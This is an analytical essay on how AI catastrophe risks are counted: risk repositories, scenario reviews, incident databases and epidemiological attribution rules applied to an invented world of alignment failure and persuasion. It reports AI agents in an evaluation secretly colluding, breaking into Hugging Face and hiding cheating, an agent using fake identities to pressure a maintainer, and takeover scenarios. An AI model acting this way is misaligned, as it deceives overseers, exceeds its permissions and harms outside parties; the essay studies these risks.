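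Counting documents instead of risks can also change the order. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8 per cent of the risks and unfair discrimination for 6 per cent, but 63 per cent of the documents mention unfair discrimination and only 33 per cent mention toxic content. The documents that cover toxic content must therefore divide it into more items on average. Multi-agent risks, in which AI systems cause harm by interacting, make up 3 per cent of the database and come from 5 per cent of the documents, or about three of the 65. One more document with a long list of these risks could noticeably raise their share.

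The individual documents also have gaps. They cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 19, so a policymaker who relied on any one of them would miss something. This is a good reason to have a repository. A low share of the risks can indicate that a subject is neglected, but not that it is unimportant. For example, only 1 per cent of the risks concern the loss of a shared reality, which could be among the main routes to persuasion-driven harm.

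### Reviews limited to very large harms

Most of the repository covers harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Each risk counts once regardless of severity, whether it is a chatbot insulting its users or an AI system exterminating them. A more selective review might therefore be more informative about catastrophes.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) covers risks that could affect whole societies or economies, following the definition in the European Union's AI Act. Uuk and colleagues' search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check thoroughly, and 86 of these met the criteria. From these 86, the team drew up 13 categories of risk and a separate list of 50 sources that contribute to the risks, including opaque neural networks, gaps in knowledge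 and unclear responsibility.

Separating sources from risks avoids only some of the confusion between causes and outcomes. One of the 13 categories, "governance", covers regulators failing to keep up with AI, which looks more like a cause of catastrophe than a catastrophe. The "control" category includes alignment failure, loss of control and rogue AI. Persuasion would mostly fall under "democracy" or "information", which covers large-scale influence on how people communicate and form beliefs. The grid story belongs under "control", and its worse version also fits "irreversible change". Uuk and colleagues call the categories distinct but interconnected, and note that systemic risks rarely have a single source.

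Small decisions about the search affect what a review like this finds. The team tested two sets of search terms on samples of results. About 13 per cent of the documents were relevant with a loose combination of words, and about 25 per cent with fixed phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", so the team used the fixed phrases. This search would miss a political scientist's paper on AI propaganda if it contained none of them, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed keywords. They also left out blogs and websites because they wanted to know how academics describe systemic risk. This excludes some scenarios about rogue AI that are better developed on internet forums than in journals.

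The 13 categories are listed alphabetically to avoid suggesting a ranking. The team calls the work purely descriptive and does not judge whether any of the risks is plausible.

AIxrisks, which appeared in November 2026 and has Peter Slattery of the MIT repository among its authors, has a much higher threshold. It deals only with existential outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. According to РБК-Украина's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), a report by a Ukrainian news outlet, the researchers screened 3,184 documents and kept the 58 that describe at least one complete path to such an outcome. That is fewer than one in fifty. The 58 documents yielded 95 scenarios, which the researchers sorted into eight families:

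- A single uncontrolled system takes power.
- Several independent systems take power.
- A coordinated group of AI systems takes power.
- People hand over authority to AI little by little until they have lost control.
- A totalitarian regime establishes itself with the help of AI.
- Automation pushes people out of work and inequality becomes extreme.
- AI helps people invent something with fatal consequences.
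- AI systems run a war.

Persuasion and deception could both occur as steps in most of the eight families, so neither is a family of its own. For example, a single AI system might gain power by persuading or deceiving people, and a dictator might use an AI system to do the same.

The researchers also wrote out a chain of events for each family. Experts can then judge how realistic each stage is, and two people who disagree about a scenario can find the stage they disagree on. In the grid story, for example, an expert could accept that the system would fool its testers but doubt that several governments would let it run their grids without an engineer. A chain can also include deception at one stage and persuasion at another, which a single label cannot. The chains resemble Chin's pathways from hazard to harm.

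The researchers warn that the number of scenarios in a family says nothing about how likely that family is. In an invented case, one family contains a single scenario with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, and another contains twenty separate scenarios with a chance of 0.1 per cent each. The second family adds up to at most 2 per cent, so it has twenty times as many scenarios and less than half the probability. (In any case, the scenario counts that РБК-Украина gives for three larger groups of families add up to 64 rather than 95, so they are no guide to how the scenarios are distributed.)

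Detail can mislead in a similar way. A story with named actors and dated events is easier to picture than a general description, but every added detail is another thing that has to come true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids telling one full story because that would add assumptions that the mechanisms of harm do not depend on. A review that keeps only complete paths to an existential outcome will tend to collect stories with many such assumptions. These stories are easier to check step by step, but each is unlikely to happen exactly as written.

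*Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review of the same kind of scenario by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, shows how inclusion rules can favour some dangers over others. It may well be the project behind AIxrisks, since Slattery works at MIT FutureTech. In its call for collaborators, *Open internship position + call for collaborators on threat model-dependent alignment*, Existential Risk Observatory explains that the project began because many leading researchers agree that advanced AI could cause extinction but disagree widely about how. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom describe a system that improves itself and takes over, while Jan Kulveit describes humans gradually losing their influence.

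The review accepts documents that substantially develop a scenario and rejects those that only cite one, so repeated mentions of a famous scenario don't add to its count. It also rejects work on misinformation that has no connection to an existential outcome. This rule is sensible for a review of existential risk, but it would exclude most research on persuasion, which measures smaller effects such as changes in opinion or voting. Research on misaligned AI, by contrast, often starts from extinction. If the final collection contained few scenarios about persuasion, the rule would partly explain why.

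### How incident databases sort what has happened

Published risks include events that may never occur, whereas incident databases contain only reported events. The best-known of these databases, the AI Incident Database, contains over 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to Slattery and colleagues.

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database. Editors check it and either open a new incident or file the report under an existing one. An event with fifty press articles is therefore one incident with fifty reports, so counting reports would mostly measure press coverage.

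The database allows several classifications of the same incident side by side, and some of them accept more than one label for the same question. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed one that records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders can list several possible failures and separate the known from the suspected. This suits press reports, which seldom explain the technical cause. Coders can also use the MIT taxonomies, where they again choose one subdomain for each incident. Whether an incident can count as both deception and a cyberattack therefore depends on which of the database's classifications the reader uses.

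The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses news coverage to track AI events. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly have done so. The distinction matters because many of the most worrying events are near misses or occur in tests.

Even deciding what counts as one event can be difficult. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), rogue agents from four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) broke into hundreds of business and government systems in the United States and Australia during the year. A database could record this as four incidents, one for each company, or as hundreds, one for each breached system, and the choice would greatly change a chart of AI incidents per year.

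### Two events from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation scored them.

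At least four of the repository's subdomains fit this event. It was a cyberattack, and the agents had dangerous capabilities. They went against their instructions, which suggests goals that their developers didn't intend. They also worked together, which makes it a multi-agent risk. A coder who had to choose one subdomain would probably pick "AI pursuing its own goals", so the cooperation between hundreds of agents would not be counted. That omission would matter because only about three of the repository's 65 documents discuss multi-agent risks.

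The attack also involved deception. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe and claims no special expertise in AI, notes that the agents communicated in secret and covered up cheating, but says there is little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Even if that is right, the attack could still be coded as intentional. In the repository's causal taxonomy, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which requires neither consciousness nor free will. Agents that broke in to learn how a test worked would meet this definition. OpenAI did not intend the attack, however, so a coder who was thinking of the company would choose "unintentional". Both labels are defensible because the rules do not specify whose intention counts.

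In the same summer, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent used fake identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program. The agent was plainly using deception to change one person's decision. The repository's best description of the method is the subdomain "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", whose examples include impersonating a fake individual. But that subdomain belongs to the domain "malicious actors and misuse", and the event may not have involved a malicious human. A coder who chooses the subdomain that fits the method may therefore put the event in the wrong domain.

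Whether the incident was also an alignment failure depends on the agent's instructions. If the testers gave it an ordinary task and it invented the fake identities itself, it was pursuing the task in a way that its users presumably did not want. If they told it to get the change accepted by any means, it did more or less what they asked.

| Label | Attack on Hugging Face | Fake-identities test |
|---|---|---|
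| Who acted | Hundreds of AI agents | One AI agent |
| Incident or hazard | Incident | Hazard, if the test harmed nobody |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Not by itself |
| Alignment failure | Yes | Depends on the instructions |
| Deception | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion of people | No sign of it | Yes, in the form of pressure |

With several labels allowed, these two events produce two entries for deception, one for persuasion, one for cyberattack and one or two for alignment failure. That makes five or six entries for two events. Nothing is wrong with this as long as nobody adds them up. It also shows that deception and persuasion can come apart: the agents that attacked Hugging Face hid what they were doing but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't try to talk a human into anything. (They may have talked each other into it, for which none of these schemes has a label.)

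Tests and incidents should also have separate totals. Testers deliberately create situations that might bring out bad behaviour, such as deception, so a rise in alarming test results could mean that AI systems have become worse or that more people are testing them.

### From records to probabilities

A single well-documented event can prove that something is possible. Before July 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that hundreds of agents would cooperate in secret, against their instructions, to attack an outside company, but we now know that they can. Such proof doesn't depend on how complete the database is or how its editors code the event.

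Estimating how often something happens is harder, because incident databases record harms but not the number of times people used an AI system without harm. If incidents and use both double in a year, the systems are as safe as before. The count also depends on whether anyone notices the harm. A company whose servers have been breached has logs to inspect and often a legal duty to report the breach. If a chatbot slowly changes its users' political opinions, there may be no specific event to record and no user who feels harmed. Deception is even harder to count, because the most successful lies are never discovered. Incident counts therefore tend to understate persuasion and deception relative to break-ins and crashes, by an unknown amount.

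The number of recorded catastrophes is zero so far, or close to it, depending on the threshold. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist whom Harvard Gazette interviewed about a study he co-wrote on AI-enabled terrorism, counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds come from laws on advanced AI. They are far below the several million deaths in Chin's definition of catastrophe, but the study is still about how to prevent the first major attack.

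A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the annual chance of one is low. Suppose AI could have caused a catastrophe of a given size in each of four years, and never did. The probability of this would be about 96 per cent (0.99⁴) if the annual chance were 1 per cent, and about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if it were 10 per cent. The four years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about one and a half. They do count against very high estimates, since a 50 per cent annual chance would give only a 6 per cent probability of four years without a catastrophe. These calculations also assume that the chance is the same every year, although AI systems change constantly. For extinction, the record will always be zero, because nobody would be left to record it.

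*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that scenarios have become more sophisticated but there are still few methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance. Collecting more scenarios does not supply those methods. Experts often disagree about the structure of a scenario as well as the numbers in it.

Records are more useful for judging single steps of a scenario. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about whether agents can cooperate without their developers noticing, and the fake-identities test is evidence about whether an agent will invent people in order to influence a real one. Both could help in estimating the chance of the grid disaster, but neither helps with the later steps, such as whether a minister would hand over the grid or whether engineers could restore power in time.

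## How to count catastrophes that have several causes

Even a forecaster who knew how likely every step of every scenario was would have to decide how to count a catastrophe that needed both an alignment failure and a successful act of persuasion. The catastrophe could be counted under alignment failure, under persuasion or under both. Several rules for this are reasonable. Depending on the rule, alignment failure in the same imaginary world is anywhere from about two to ten times as large a danger as persuasion.

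### An invented world

This example uses 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 44 end in catastrophe. The numbers are invented and are not a forecast, but their proportions fit two statements in Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*. "Persuasion" is short for persuasion-driven harm.

| Number of futures | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | Alignment failure leads to catastrophe without persuasion |
| 4 | Persuasion leads to catastrophe without alignment failure |
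| 6 | Both occur, and the catastrophe needs both |
| 4 | Both occur, and either alone would have been enough |
| 956 | No catastrophe |

The grid story belongs with the six futures that need both causes. Without the unintended goal, the system would have had no reason to cut the power, and if the officials had refused its proposal, it would not have controlled the grid. Causes like these are jointly necessary. *Compound existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the real example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The collision was only possible because a terrorist attack on another airport had diverted planes, and congestion where they landed kept them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

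In the four futures where either cause would have been enough, the catastrophe is overdetermined. In one of them, a misaligned system might be about to release a pathogen while AI propaganda has brought two nuclear powers close to war. Stopping only the system or only the propaganda would still leave the other to cause a catastrophe.

### Counting every catastrophe a cause takes part in

A cause's involvement count is the number of catastrophes in which it is present, including those that also have other causes. The count is 30 + 6 + 4 = 40 for alignment failure and 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 for persuasion.

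These add up to 54, although there are only 44 catastrophes, because the ten shared futures are counted twice. The inclusion–exclusion method corrects this by subtracting the overlap once from the sum.

catastrophes with either cause = 40 + 14 − 10 = 44

The formula needs the size of the overlap. If two research teams separately report 40 and 14, a reader can't work out the total from those figures alone. It could be as low as 40, if every persuasion case also involved alignment failure, or as high as 54, if none did.

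### Counting what would not have happened

The removal count is the number of catastrophes that would not happen if a given cause were absent and all else stayed the same. Without alignment failure, the 30 futures that involve it alone would be safe, and so would the 6 that need both causes. The 4 overdetermined futures would still end in catastrophe, because persuasion alone is enough to cause it. The removal count for alignment failure is 30 + 6 = 36. For persuasion, it is the 4 futures that involve persuasion alone plus the 6 that need both causes, or 10.

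"All else stayed the same" is hard to apply when one cause can produce another. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) discusses this difficulty in medicine. A better diet prevents some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, so an estimate that holds blood pressure fixed misses part of the benefit. Likewise, if the misaligned system were doing the persuading in the invented world's four overdetermined futures, solving alignment would stop the persuasion too, and alignment failure's removal count would rise from 36 to 40. The figure of 36 is correct only if the persuasion in those four futures comes from somewhere else, such as a government propaganda department.

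### Dividing the catastrophes up

Counting only the catastrophes that involve just one of the two causes would avoid the overlap. That gives 30 for alignment failure and 4 for persuasion, but leaves out the 10 that involve both.

Critch and Tsimerman's earliest-category rule keeps all 44 futures. If alignment failure is first on the list, all ten shared futures go there, and the counts are 40 for alignment failure and 4 for persuasion. If persuasion is first, the counts are 30 and 14. In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) propose a related method for diseases, in which a fixed sequence of risk factors determines how to divide their combined effect. A fixed sequence is easiest to defend when the causes happen in that order, but alignment failure and persuasion have no set order in the invented world.

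The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. It comes from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide a joint gain among the people who had produced it. With two causes there are two orders:

- Remove alignment failure first. This prevents 36 catastrophes and leaves 8, which removing persuasion then prevents.
- Remove persuasion first. This prevents 10 catastrophes and leaves 34, which removing alignment failure then prevents.

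Alignment failure's share is 35, the average of 36 and 34. Persuasion's share is 9, the average of 8 and 10. The shares add up to 44.

With only two causes, a shortcut is to split the shared futures equally between them, which gives 30 + 5 = 35 and 4 + 5 = 9. This works whether the shared futures are jointly necessary or overdetermined. If a catastrophe needs both causes, the one removed first gets the credit for preventing it, and if either cause is enough, the one removed last does. Each cause is removed first in half of the orders and last in the other half.

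Epidemiologists use the same construction under the name "average attributable fraction". Ferguson and colleagues build it from a simpler quantity, the share of disease that disappears when a risk factor *j* goes, given that a set of other factors *S* has already gone:

share for *j* after *S* = [P(disease without *S*) − P(disease without *S* and *j*)] / P(disease)

For alignment failure after persuasion, this is (34 − 0) / 44, or 77 per cent. The shares add up to the same total whatever order the factors are taken in, but the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of factors. Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to ten risk factors for stroke, which have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so they averaged over a random sample of orders and suggest using at least 1,000.

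| Rule | Alignment failure | Persuasion | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 30 + 6 + 4 = 40 | 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 | 54 | 2.9 |
| Removal | 30 + 6 = 36 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 46 | 3.6 |
| Only one of the two causes | 30 | 4 | 34 | 7.5 |
| Earliest category, alignment failure first | 30 + 10 = 40 | 4 | 44 | 10 |
| Earliest category, persuasion first | 30 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 44 | 2.1 |
| Shapley value | (36 + 34) / 2 = 35 | (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 | 44 | 3.9 |

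Two researchers could agree about what happens in all 1,000 futures and still publish ratios of 10 and 2.1 because they counted the shared cases differently. A claim that alignment failure is "ten times the risk" of persuasion therefore means little until its author explains how they counted those cases.

The choice of counting rule affects the ratio between the two causes more than their ranking. Alignment failure comes out ahead in every row. 30 futures involve only alignment failure and 4 involve only persuasion, and any rule that treats the two causes alike adds the same number of shared cases to each, so no amount of overlap can reverse the order. The earliest-category rule can reverse it. If there were 27 shared futures and persuasion came first on the list, persuasion would lead by 31 to 30.

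### Are removal counts mutually exclusive?

In a 2021 forum exchange about AI persuasion, one participant proposed measuring the risk from a problem as the probability that an existential catastrophe happens but would not have happened in an otherwise identical world where that problem was solved. This is the removal count expressed as a probability. The participant added that this definition makes the risks mutually exclusive, so that no catastrophe counts towards two of them.

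If the risks were mutually exclusive, their probabilities couldn't add up to more than 100 per cent, so if there were twenty of equal size, none could exceed 5 per cent. Someone who could think of many dangers that seemed about as plausible as persuasion would then have a reason to think the risk from persuasion was small.

The invented world is a counterexample, since its six jointly necessary futures count towards both removal totals. How far the sum is from 44 depends on what the ten shared futures are like:

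| The ten shared futures | Removal, alignment failure | Removal, persuasion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 need both causes | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| 6 need both, 4 are overdetermined | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| 5 need both, 5 are overdetermined | 35 | 9 | 44 |
| All 10 are overdetermined | 30 | 4 | 34 |

In general, the sum of the two removal counts equals the number of catastrophes, plus the number that need both causes, minus the number that are overdetermined. The third row adds up to the correct total of 44 only because the five futures counted twice offset the five that aren't counted at all. So a sum that matches the total doesn't show that the counts are mutually exclusive.

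With more causes, the failure can be much larger. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that happens only if twenty separate problems all go unsolved. Solving any one of them would prevent it, so each has a removal probability of 30 per cent. The twenty figures add up to 600 per cent, and the 5 per cent limit does not apply.

The claim would still be right if all shared catastrophes were overdetermined. Removal counts would then be mutually exclusive and add up to less than the total, so the limit on the size of each risk would hold. The same participant expected many catastrophes to be overdetermined, because a society that coordinated badly enough to let persuasion ruin it would probably be failing at much else. So the argument depends on whether most shared catastrophes require several AI dangers together or could result from any one of them. The detailed scenarios suggest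 that the first kind is common, though nobody has counted. For example, if a system must first fool its testers and then win over a minister, preventing either step would prevent the catastrophe.

### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists argued decades ago about how to count cancers that have several causes. In their usual model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause (Rothman and Greenland 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*). For example, a head injury may disturb someone's balance for life, and years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail are all components of one sufficient cause, and removing any of them would have prevented the fracture.

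In these terms, each of the six futures in which the catastrophe requires both causes has one sufficient cause, whose components include alignment failure and persuasion. Each of the four overdetermined futures has two complete sufficient causes.

The removal count also has a counterpart, the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Rothman and Greenland illustrate it with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who neither smoke nor drink, there is 1 case per 100,000 person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year). The rate is 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent, are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk, it would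 have been 4, so 8 of the 12, or 67 per cent, are attributable to drinking. The two fractions add up to 142 per cent because some of the cases needed both habits and are counted under each.

In the invented world, the attributable fractions are 36/44 (82 per cent) for alignment failure and 10/44 (23 per cent) for persuasion. They add up to 105 per cent.

Some scientists have gone wrong by forgetting that one case can have several causes. In the 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much of it that far less than 40 per cent was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because it assumes that every case has only one cause. A sum of attributable fractions "has no upper limit",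 so the critics could not use subtraction to show that 40 per cent was too high, though it may well have been. It would be the same mistake to argue that persuasion must be a small danger because alignment failure already accounts for 82 per cent of the catastrophes.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether fractions from a single statistical model can add up to more than 100 per cent. It cites Rowe, Powell and Flanders for the view that they can, because several risk factors can contribute to the same case of disease. This view is right if "attributable" means "would not have occurred without".

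Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, use an example that is close to the one with the 1,000 futures. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 35 develop a disease. Smoking and asbestos jointly cause 21 of the cases, and smoking without asbestos causes 9. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 per cent, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 per cent. (Pearce and Greenland print 61 per cent for asbestos, which seems to be a slip.)

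Sums far above 100 per cent also occur in estimates for real populations. According to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the fractions would add up to almost 270 per cent for ischaemic heart disease, which has many known risk factors, and to 133 per cent for lung cancer. A common correction is to multiply the shares of cases that would remain without each factor. In the head and neck example, 25 per cent of cases remain without smoking and 33 per cent without drinking. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.33 leaves about 8 per cent, so the two habits together account for 92 per cent. This is correct, because without either habit the rate would be 1 instead of 12.

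The correction can never produce more than 100 per cent, but it can still be wrong because it assumes that each factor has the same proportional effect whether or not the other is present. In the invented world, 8/44 of the catastrophes remain without alignment failure and 34/44 remain without persuasion. Multiplying these fractions gives 14 per cent, which implies that solving both problems would prevent only 86 per cent of the catastrophes, when it would actually prevent all of them. The separate figures for two AI dangers don't determine their joint effect, so finding it requires asking about it directly.

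### Adding deception

Now suppose that somebody, human or AI, uses deception in 40 of the 44 catastrophes: 28 of the 30 that involve only alignment failure, 2 of the 4 that involve only persuasion, and all 10 that involve both. If a report listed deception as a third category, its involvement counts would be 40 for alignment failure, 14 for persuasion and 40 for deception. These add up to 94, more than twice the number of catastrophes.

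Inclusion–exclusion also works with three causes. One adds the three counts, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and then adds back once the futures that have all three causes, because these have been added three times and subtracted three times. Alignment failure and persuasion share 10 futures, alignment failure and deception share 38, persuasion and deception share 12, and 10 futures have all three.

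40 + 14 + 40 − (10 + 38 + 12) + 10 = 44

Applying this formula to published estimates requires four overlaps that hardly anyone reports. Engineers have a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes, when one event feeds several branches.

The Shapley shares always add up to 44, but adding deception to the list of causes changes the other causes' shares. This example assumes that none of the 40 catastrophes with deception could have happened without it. In the 28 futures that need alignment failure and deception, each cause now gets half the credit, where alignment failure used to get all of it. Where a future needs all three causes, each gets a third. In the four overdetermined futures, deception gets two-thirds because it is always needed, while only one of the other two is. Alignment failure's share drops from 35 to about 18.7 and persuasion's from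 9 to about 5.7, and deception gets about 19.7. These shares change even though the 1,000 futures are as dangerous as before. Adding electricity, which all 44 catastrophes presumably need, would change them again.

Rothman and Greenland describe a similar case, a claim widely publicized in 1960 that environmental factors cause as much as 90 per cent of cancer. They point out that if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, the right figure is 100 per cent for cancer and for every other disease, because some such factor is part of every sufficient cause. The figure is that high because the category is so broad. "Deception" is narrower than "environment", but it is still broad enough in AI scenarios that a high count is unsurprising.

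A better way to present the invented world is to keep the groups that don't overlap as rows and record deception in columns:

| | With deception | Without deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure only | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Persuasion only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 4 | 44 |

This approach counts each scenario only once and still shows that deception occurs in nearly all of them. It treats deception as a mechanism rather than an alternative to alignment failure.

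The table doesn't show how much deception contributes to the danger, because that also depends on how often deception occurs in the 956 futures that turn out well. If it occurred in 900 of them, it would be slightly more common in the safe futures (94 per cent) than in the catastrophic ones (91 per cent), so it wouldn't be a warning sign. If it occurred in 100 of them, 40 of the 140 futures with deception would end in catastrophe, compared with 4 of the 860 without it. Even that wouldn't prove that deception was the cause, since misaligned systems might lie and do harm for the same reason.

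### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. His main example is war between great powers. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagined a button that rules out such a war for the next century, and guessed that it would cut the total risk by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, the button would reduce it by about one in sixty, or more than a percentage point. By comparison, he puts the risk from asteroids far below 1 per cent.

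Ord's test is a removal count. He applies it to both risk factors and direct risks, so he can compare war with asteroids even though they are different kinds of thing. He also says that the results "don't have to add to one". Removing one cause may achieve less if another has already been removed. In the invented world, removing persuasion prevents 10 catastrophes if nothing else has changed, but only 8 if alignment failure has already been removed.

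To remove deception, the button would make every lie in these futures impossible. If all 40 catastrophes with deception depended on it, the total would fall from 44 to 4, and deception would have a larger removal count than alignment failure. If half of them would have happened anyway, perhaps because the system was strong enough not to need lies, the total would fall only to 24. Either figure could help someone decide whether to fund a lie detector for AI, but neither should be added to the counts for other risks, because most of the same futures are already counted under alignment failure.

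*The Precipice* also discusses how separate risks combine into a total. *A critique of The Precipice* finds fault with several other parts of the same chapter but calls this part very solid and notes that it brings out some counterintuitive results. If two independent catastrophes have a 10 and a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28 per cent. Eliminating the smaller risk would lower the total by 8 percentage points, and eliminating the larger one would lower it by 18. With risks of 10 and 90 per cent, the total is 91 per cent. Eliminating the smaller risk would lower that total by 1 point and eliminating the larger one would lower it by 81, although the larger risk is only nine times as likely.

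The total risk also depends on how the risks are correlated. If the 10 per cent risk occurred only in futures that the 20 per cent risk would ruin, the total would be 20 per cent, and eliminating the smaller risk would not reduce it. If the two never coincided, the total would be 30 per cent. Ord expects most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation, which brings the total closer to 20 per cent.

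In these sums, each risk is assumed to be enough by itself, so every overlap is overdetermined. Ord is more sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two misfortunes have to coincide. If each has a chance of one in a hundred and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. By that reasoning, the ten shared futures look like too many, because two independent events with probabilities of 40 and 14 in 1,000 would coincide in fewer than one future out of 1,000. But alignment failure and persuasion are not independent if a misaligned system does the persuading, as in the grid story. Ord's objection therefore applies to scenarios that need an unrelated propaganda campaign at the right moment, but not to those in which one AI system supplies several of the causes.

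Ord warns that the concept of a risk factor can be too convenient. Almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, probably lowers existential risk a little, so people could use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to do. People could reason the same way about deception. For example, a project against misleading advertisements concerns deception, but it may have no effect on whether an AI system can fool its testers.

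### Choosing a rule

The total risk depends only on the number of catastrophes, here 44 in 1,000, or 4.4 per cent, so there is no need to divide them among causes. Someone who has only a separate figure for each cause also needs the sizes of the overlaps to calculate the total by inclusion–exclusion.

The removal count is the right measure of the value of solving one problem completely. *The Precipice* defines a problem's importance as the value of solving it. In the invented world, solving alignment would prevent 36 catastrophes. The 4 overdetermined catastrophes in which alignment failure is present add nothing to that value, because they would happen anyway. Someone who plans to solve both problems should expect to prevent 44 catastrophes, not the 46 they would get by adding the two removal counts (36 + 10).

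In practice, hardly anyone can tell whether a catastrophe with several causes would have happened without one of them. But a cause's removal count must be at least the number of catastrophes with only that cause, and at most its involvement count. That puts it between 30 and 40 for alignment failure and between 4 and 14 for persuasion. An estimate could give these ranges instead of single numbers.

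A funder also needs to know how tractable a problem is, as well as how important it is. *A critique of The Precipice* faults Ord for spending much effort on estimating how large each risk is and hardly any on how tractable it is, although he considers both essential. If a million dollars could solve a fifth of the persuasion problem but only a hundredth of the alignment problem, spending it on persuasion would prevent 2 catastrophes, while spending it on alignment would prevent 0.36.

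A fair division of the total among causes, such as a pie chart or a settlement between companies that share the blame, calls for the Shapley value, because the shares add up to the total and don't depend on the order in which the causes are listed. But such a division may not describe anything real. Rothman and Greenland discuss yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one of them develop the trait and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the diet causes it. Every case needs both the genes and the corn, and Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way" to allocate a portion of the causation to either. The Shapley value would give each of them half, but that split is a convention about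 credit and can't be discovered by studying the birds.

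## Argued estimates of persuasion against alignment failure

The proportions of the invented world match Beth Barnes's guess, in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, that persuasion is about a tenth as large a threat as alignment failure. Few other people have published a ratio of this kind. In a forum exchange the same year, one participant put alignment failure at a hundred times persuasion and another at one to five times. These are personal guesses based on little data, so the reasons people gave matter more than the numbers. Most of the apparent conflict between the numbers comes from differences in what they measure.

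### How persuasion could lead to a locked-in future

Barnes starts from competition between ideologies. People generally want to preserve their beliefs and impose them on others, and the ideologies that encourage this tend to grow. Their growth has been limited so far because believers drift away, the message changes as people pass it on to their children, and true ideas have some advantage over false ones. Highly persuasive AI would weaken all of these limits. An ideology could then keep its members and be passed on almost unchanged, whether or not it was true, and the most aggressive ideologies would spread furthest.

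People who feared that a rival's AI would manipulate their children would have a reason to show them only approved material. Barnes thinks that in the extreme case, the world could end up with stable authoritarianism or with ideological groups that have cut themselves off from each other. Such a world would make little moral progress and poor collective decisions, including about technologies that could destroy it. A permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, whereas poor decision-making is a risk factor for one.

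AI persuasion can do harm even if nobody sets out to spread propaganda. If a company trains an assistant on customers' ratings, the assistant will tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. Training a system to persuade is also easier than training it to explain things correctly, because paid testers can report whether they were convinced, while checking an explanation takes an expert. Barnes calls the difficulty of training for correct explanations a special case of the alignment problem, so the risks from persuasion and alignment failure overlap before any catastrophe has begun. In her central forecast for ten years ahead, authoritarian states control their populations more effectively, democracies are more polarised, and the world is heading for an ordinary alignment failure.

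### The window before long-term planning

In Barnes's argument, persuasive AI matters as a separate danger mainly if it arrives early. Once AI systems can make strategic plans over months and across many fields, the main worry is that they will seek power, and manipulation becomes one of their tools. Barnes therefore estimated the chance that each of three persuasive systems would become possible first:

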